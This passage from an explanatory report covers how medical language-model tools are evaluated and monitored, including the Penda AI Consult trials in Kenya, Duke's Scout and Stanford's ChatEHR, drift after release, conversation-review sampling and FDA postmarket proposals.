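| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

In the first month, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left problems unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see the alerts. The software slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once, so some alerts arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

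Penda sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching should expect a smaller effect.

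The reduction in errors may also be smaller than the table shows. The physicians graded written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

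Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. About 60% of patients didn't answer a follow-up call eight days later. Among those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

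### The randomised trial at Penda

A later trial at Penda focused on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes without knowing which group each patient was in.

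An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients came from a different mix of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial neither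 demonstrated a benefit nor ruled one out.

A press statement from the University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, has a more positive headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care tral*. Records did improve with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

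Several factors may explain why better records did not lead to a clear improvement in outcomes. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room to improve. Clinicians also often disregarded the tool's advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, they fully followed 195 and ignored 232, and the expert panel considered most of their decisions about the alerts unjustified. Unlike the rollout, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

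The trial's control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, so some control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. During the rollout, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and they may have kept those habits after losing access.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. They estimate that a trial of rarer outcomes, such as death or hospital admission, would need more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If the tool makes that kind of difference once in 5,000 visits, the trial would probably have included only one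 such case.

Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. The panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda had earlier audited 100 visits with a previous version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. The two results are not directly comparable because red alerts are not a random sample of the tool's output. Still, an audit of 100 visits could easily have missed a problem that affects 1% or 2% of visits.

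Even a modest benefit could be worth the money. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees come to $8 per failure prevented. That figure excludes software development, training and support. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

### Trials of chatbots for patients

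Few trials so far have measured the health of patients who use a chatbot. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) covers a trial of a generative AI chatbot for expectant and new mothers. The trial found no reduction in anxiety or depression. About one in eight women has depressive symptoms in the perinatal period, so even a small effect could have helped many people.

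Scoring the chatbot's replies could not have shown whether it would help, because a reply can be accurate and kind without making anyone less depressed. When a trial like this finds no benefit, the provider needs to know how much people used the chatbot. Better reminders might help if they rarely opened it, but if they used it every day and felt no better, the provider has to change the treatment. Including many women who had no symptoms at the start could also hide a benefit for women who did, because those without symptoms can't improve much.

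Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot that supports the transition from primary care to a specialist and one of a primary care chatbot that researchers designed with the community. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that specialist consultations are more efficient when patients have first given their history to a language model. Efficiency is a suitable outcome to measure if a provider claims only that its product saves time, but a provider that claims to improve patients' health has to measure their health.

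### When a trial is worth the cost and delay

The Penda trial enrolled its patients in under three months, but its results appeared almost a year later, when far better models than GPT-4o were available. A provider that waits for a trial may end up with good evidence about a model it no longer wants to use.

Waiting to use AI Consult can also harm patients if the system works. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a year without it would lead to about 2,000 avoidable failures. At the unfavourable end of the range, using it would cause about 400 extra failures a year. On these figures, Penda has a good case for using the tool while collecting more evidence.

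The case for earlier access is strongest where usual care is poor or absent. Judging from the error reductions in the rollout study, about 57% of visits without the tool involved a treatment error. Clinical officers in Kenya often have no senior colleague to consult, so even an imperfect second opinion could help. Agweyu and colleagues expect the tool might do more good in clinics with fewer resources than Penda, because care there has more room to improve.

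But the same clinics may benefit less from the tool and be less likely to notice when it does harm if they lack Penda's electronic records, regular audits and managers who can coach clinicians. At Penda, the tool's effect on errors grew after managers coached clinicians. A provider also can't always rely on a regulator to decide whether a tool should be used. Kenya's medical device regulator concluded that AI Consult was outside its scope, although ethics committees and county authorities did review the trial.

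The case for early access to the portal assistant is stronger at night, when patients would otherwise decide alone, than during the day, when nurses triage them. Suppose the assistant under-triages 8% of emergencies, compared with 15% for patients who decide alone and 3% for the nurses. If 200 of the year's 500 emergencies happen at night, the assistant would prevent 14 missed emergencies a year at night, but cause 15 more during the day if every patient switched to it. The clinic could justify offering it only at night, under a separate limit set in advance.

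A trial is most valuable when usual care is already good, as it is on the nurse line, because a system that seems accurate could still make care worse. When a tool only drafts text for a clinician to check, measuring errors and time in a limited release may be enough.

If a provider can't offer the system to everyone at once, a trial doesn't have to delay access. Half of Penda's clinicians had to wait for AI Consult during the rollout, and choosing them at random made them a comparison group. The clinic could likewise start by offering the assistant at night to a random half of its patients. It would need about 320 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in under-triage from 15% to 8%. Collecting that many would take one clinic more than three years, but a manufacturer could do it in about three months with a dozen similar clinics.

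## Keeping the evidence valid after release

Test results may no longer apply once the system, its users or the way they use it changes. Suppose the portal assistant meets its limits and goes live in January. By July, the company that hosts the model has replaced the version the manufacturer tested with a newer one, and someone has shortened the prompt to make replies faster. The clinic has taken over a retired doctor's patients, many of them over 80, and regular users have learned to skip the assistant's questions by typing "just tell me if it's serious".

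An assistant's performance can change after release, for better or worse, even if its software stays the same. This change is called drift. The FDA asked the public for comments on the problem in September 2025. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance*, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and user behaviour among the causes. A new guideline can also make previously correct advice wrong.

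Clinical tools routinely change after release. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke Health that searches a patient's record and answers clinicians' questions with citations. In a randomised trial in seven specialties in late 2025, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%. Two-thirds of the 2,635 people who had used Scout by August 2026 started after its system-wide launch that July. Around the same time, the team replaced the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window, partly to save money. A user who doesn't enter earlier dates could now miss an operation from 2019. The trial's results may still hold, but Yeh and colleagues did not measure Scout's performance again.

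### Fixed versions and repeated tests

The manufacturer can ask the host for a fixed version of the model, so that the model changes only when the manufacturer decides to switch. Hosts eventually withdraw old versions, so the contract should also guarantee enough notice to test the replacement.

The host might still change something without announcing it. To detect this, Innolitics suggests rerunning a set of test cases every night. The portal assistant, for example, could answer the same 100 saved messages each time. If it usually recommended emergency care for about 12 of them and suddenly recommended it for 25, the manufacturer would know that something had changed, though not whether the new answers were better.

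After any change to the model, prompt, retrieval sources or interface, the manufacturer should rerun the tests the assistant passed before release. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine does this for ChatEHR. Clinicians use ChatEHR to ask questions about a patient's record, and it also performs seven fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each new fixed task, the team collects real cases with answers that clinicians have checked, and reruns them whenever the underlying model changes. The team also periodically extracts some of the same patients' records again, because a model can fail for lack of data. For example, if a laboratory starts sending results in a format ChatEHR can't read, ChatEHR's answers may be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

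A model needs retesting even after a safety fix. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were trying out a prompt for discharge summaries found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The mistakes looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot them. The team added an instruction to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first to that prompt and later to the standing instructions for all users. The instruction is sensible, but it could affect any answer that involves medicines.

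If the manufacturer reruns the same 150 emergencies and adjusts the assistant until it passes them, the result no longer supports the 2% limit, because the assistant may have improved only on those cases. The manufacturer should keep a separate set of cases for the final check and regularly add recent emergencies to it.

### Reviewing a sample of conversations

A fixed test set contains only the problems that someone thought to include, so clinicians also need to read what the assistant tells patients. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a serious error when the assistant is released. Serious errors here include dangerous advice about medicines and missing warnings, as well as under-triage. The clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of conversations it has to review is:

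> *n* = (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 800

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. In 800 conversations, the clinic would expect 8 serious errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. With a much smaller sample, it would often mistake one rate for the other.

The assistant handles about 830 conversations a month, so the time needed depends on how many of them the clinicians read.

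| Conversations reviewed | Reviews per month | Time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 830 | About 1 month |
| One in five, at random | 167 | About 5 months |
| One in ten, at random | 83 | Nearly 10 months |
| The riskiest tenth | 83 | About 6 weeks |

Reading one in ten conversations, at five minutes each, takes about seven hours a month, which a clinic could probably manage. But if the clinic chose them at random, about 160 conversations would contain a serious error before it had reviewed enough, twice as many as at the old error rate.

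The last row of the table applies if the riskiest tenth of conversations contains 60% of the serious errors, which makes the error rate in that group 6%. If that rate doubles to 12%, the clinic needs only about 120 reviews to detect the rise, which takes six weeks instead of ten months at the same workload.

Random sampling is especially poor at finding under-triage. A random 800 conversations would include about 40 emergencies, of which the assistant would miss about one if its miss rate were 2%, and one or two if it were 4%. The clinic could instead review conversations in which a patient mentioned chest pain or a sudden headache and the assistant advised waiting, along with any followed by a hospital visit within three days. Reviewing only the conversations that the assistant labelled as emergencies would leave out the emergencies it failed to recognise.

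A second language model can help with the selection. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested answers based on European heart guidelines and found that claims disputed by an automated judge were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen claims. But the judge's performance can drift too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking the judge's version and rechecking it periodically.

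The clinic still needs a small random sample, reported separately, in case a new kind of error appears in conversations that look harmless.

Reviewers may also agree too readily with what they read. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI-written notes, suggests that for one note in 20, clinicians write their own brief version before looking at the AI's draft. This makes omissions easier to notice. A reviewer of the portal assistant could likewise choose an urgency level before seeing its advice.

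Frequent updates make the results harder to interpret. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is a trial protocol for a chatbot that advises patients after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Under the protocol, researchers read every conversation daily, two experts review a random 20% of responses each week, and the team uses the errors to update the system weekly. This fixes problems quickly, but at the portal's volume a 20% sample would provide only about 38 reviews of each version.

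### What health systems have found

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence on monitoring AI in live use, and most of it came from wealthy countries and from fields such as radiology. Stanford's account of monitoring ChatEHR is among the most detailed for a language model. Software split ChatEHR's summaries into claims and checked each against the patient's record. In a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, the 719 summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it.

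The average had been 2.49 in the pilot that July, so the summaries did not get noticeably worse as ChatEHR spread from about 150 users to more than 1,000. But summaries made up only 30% of ChatEHR's responses, and the check did not grade errors by harm.

Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where a language model advised clinicians in 2024. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the model invented or garbled something in 50 visits (3.4%) and gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Checking only for invented or garbled content would have missed at least 65 of the visits with harmful advice. In 67 visits, the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, so a provider would need to know how serious the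 harms and the removed risks were to judge its overall effect.

Duke found a rare failure in May 2026, after Scout had been in use for eight months. Part of the system could stop working partway through a search, and Scout would then write an answer without any evidence. The team moved its evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. An earlier review of 187 claims had found none that were invented, but by the rule of three, the true rate of invented claims could still have been as high as 1.6%.

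Scout's users can also save and share prompts, and each prompt is in effect a new task. By August they had saved 752 prompts, two of which had completed the health system's full approval. To share a prompt with up to five people, a team must show more than 85% success on at least five patients. If the team tests only five, the prompt must succeed on all of them, but a prompt that fails for 20% of patients overall would still pass about a third of the time.

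### Incident reports and stopping rules

People who use a system notice problems that reviewers miss, but they report few of them. At Stanford, only about 5% of users rated ChatEHR's responses. Ratings of patient-history summaries were 72.6% positive, although half of the summaries in the sample had at least two unsupported claims. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, reports that voluntary feedback fell after the pilot at a Belgian university hospital where 1,028 people used a chatbot built into the record system.

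Patients who use the portal are even less able to report errors. Someone whom the assistant wrongly told to stay home may never learn of the mistake, or may be too ill to report it. So the clinic should get lists of emergency visits and deaths from local hospitals and compare them with the assistant's conversations.

A useful report includes the full conversation, the version of the assistant and what happened to the patient. Duke logs every use of a saved prompt and the response, so it can identify who else may have received a faulty answer. The portal's staff could use similar logs to phone other patients who had received the same bad advice. Reports also need to reach the manufacturer, because a clinic may see one missed asthma attack as bad luck when similar misses at a dozen clinics would reveal a pattern. RAPS reports that an FDA advisory committee also suggested a central database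 of errors.

The clinic should decide in advance which findings will make it act. These rules are invented examples.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version exceeds the 2% or 10% limit in tests | Keep the old version |
| At least 13 serious errors in 800 random conversations | Investigate and review more conversations |
| Two emergencies missed for the same reason in a month | Send similar messages straight to a nurse |
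| A death or serious injury that the advice may have caused | Suspend the assistant the same day |

If the error rate had not changed, the second rule would still raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. A clinic that repeated the check on new conversations every month would have a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is tolerable if an alarm triggers an investigation, but not if it shuts down the service.

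Suspending the assistant can also hurt patients. If it misses 2% of emergencies and patients who decide alone miss 15%, switching it off at night for a month would lead to about two extra missed emergencies. Returning to an earlier version is often safer, if the host still offers it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that institutions keep the ability to suspend a system or restore its previous version. It also warns that a system can get worse for one group of patients while its overall accuracy stays the same.

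### The FDA's postmarket proposals and TEMPO

In its September 2025 request, the FDA noted that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked how manufacturers and hospitals detect worsening performance, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they divide this work between experts and software. It asked for methods already in wide clinical use and proposed no rules.

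The August 2026 discussion paper discussed above goes further. It suggests rerunning benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review samples of real use, and monitoring for drift, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer could also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes expected changes and may let the manufacturer make some of them without a new application. The plan has to be part of the original application, so a manufacturer needs to think about future model updates while still designing the product.

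Current US quality rules require new checks after a design change, but Lenz points out that a generative system's performance can drift even when its design stays the same. The FDA hasn't settled who should monitor for this. According to Arnold & Porter, it asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions and others. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that providers and the organisations using their systems divide these duties explicitly in their contracts. For the portal assistant, the manufacturer is better placed to rerun tests and combine results, while the clinic can find out what happened to its patients.

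A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some manufacturers collect data before the FDA authorises their devices. The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) announced it in December 2025, alongside a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas, including diabetes and heart disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. It may agree not to enforce the authorisation requirement while they take part. In return, manufacturers share data on their devices' performance and are expected to apply for authorisation later. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

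The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page limits the programme to devices that support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and pose no potential for serious risk, and the portal assistant would meet neither condition.

TEMPO should produce evidence from ordinary care, but its notice doesn't require a comparison group. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so better scores after two months of phone therapy wouldn't show that the therapy worked. Manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which makes it more important that they tell patients the device is unproven.

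### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitor their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study measures one version with one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it says, continues as the product changes and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the change, but it is right that a study measures only one version, as the Penda trial's results for GPT-4o illustrate.

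The main objection is that patients are exposed to errors while the provider collects the evidence. Suppose the manufacturer tested the portal assistant on only 50 emergencies, instead of 150, before release and allowed no misses. An assistant that misses 4% of emergencies, twice the limit, would have a 13% chance of passing the smaller test and a 0.2% chance of passing the larger one. After release, the clinic would need to review about 390 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. That would take more than nine months even if the clinic identified every emergency, and the assistant would miss about 16 of the 390.

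The trade would be a bad one here, because the manufacturer could avoid most of the risk by testing the assistant on 100 more old messages. It makes more sense when getting the missing evidence would require a trial lasting years, and errors are mild or quick to show up, as with a tool that drafts appointment reminders.

AI systems need monitoring after release, but they often don't get it. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous way to detect drift. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but don't always.

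Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the new postmarket controls may require legal powers the agency doesn't have. Without a way to enforce the monitoring, the FDA could end up with less evidence before release and little more afterwards. It could reduce that risk by making authorisation temporary, so that manufacturers would have to stop selling the product if they didn't deliver the promised data.
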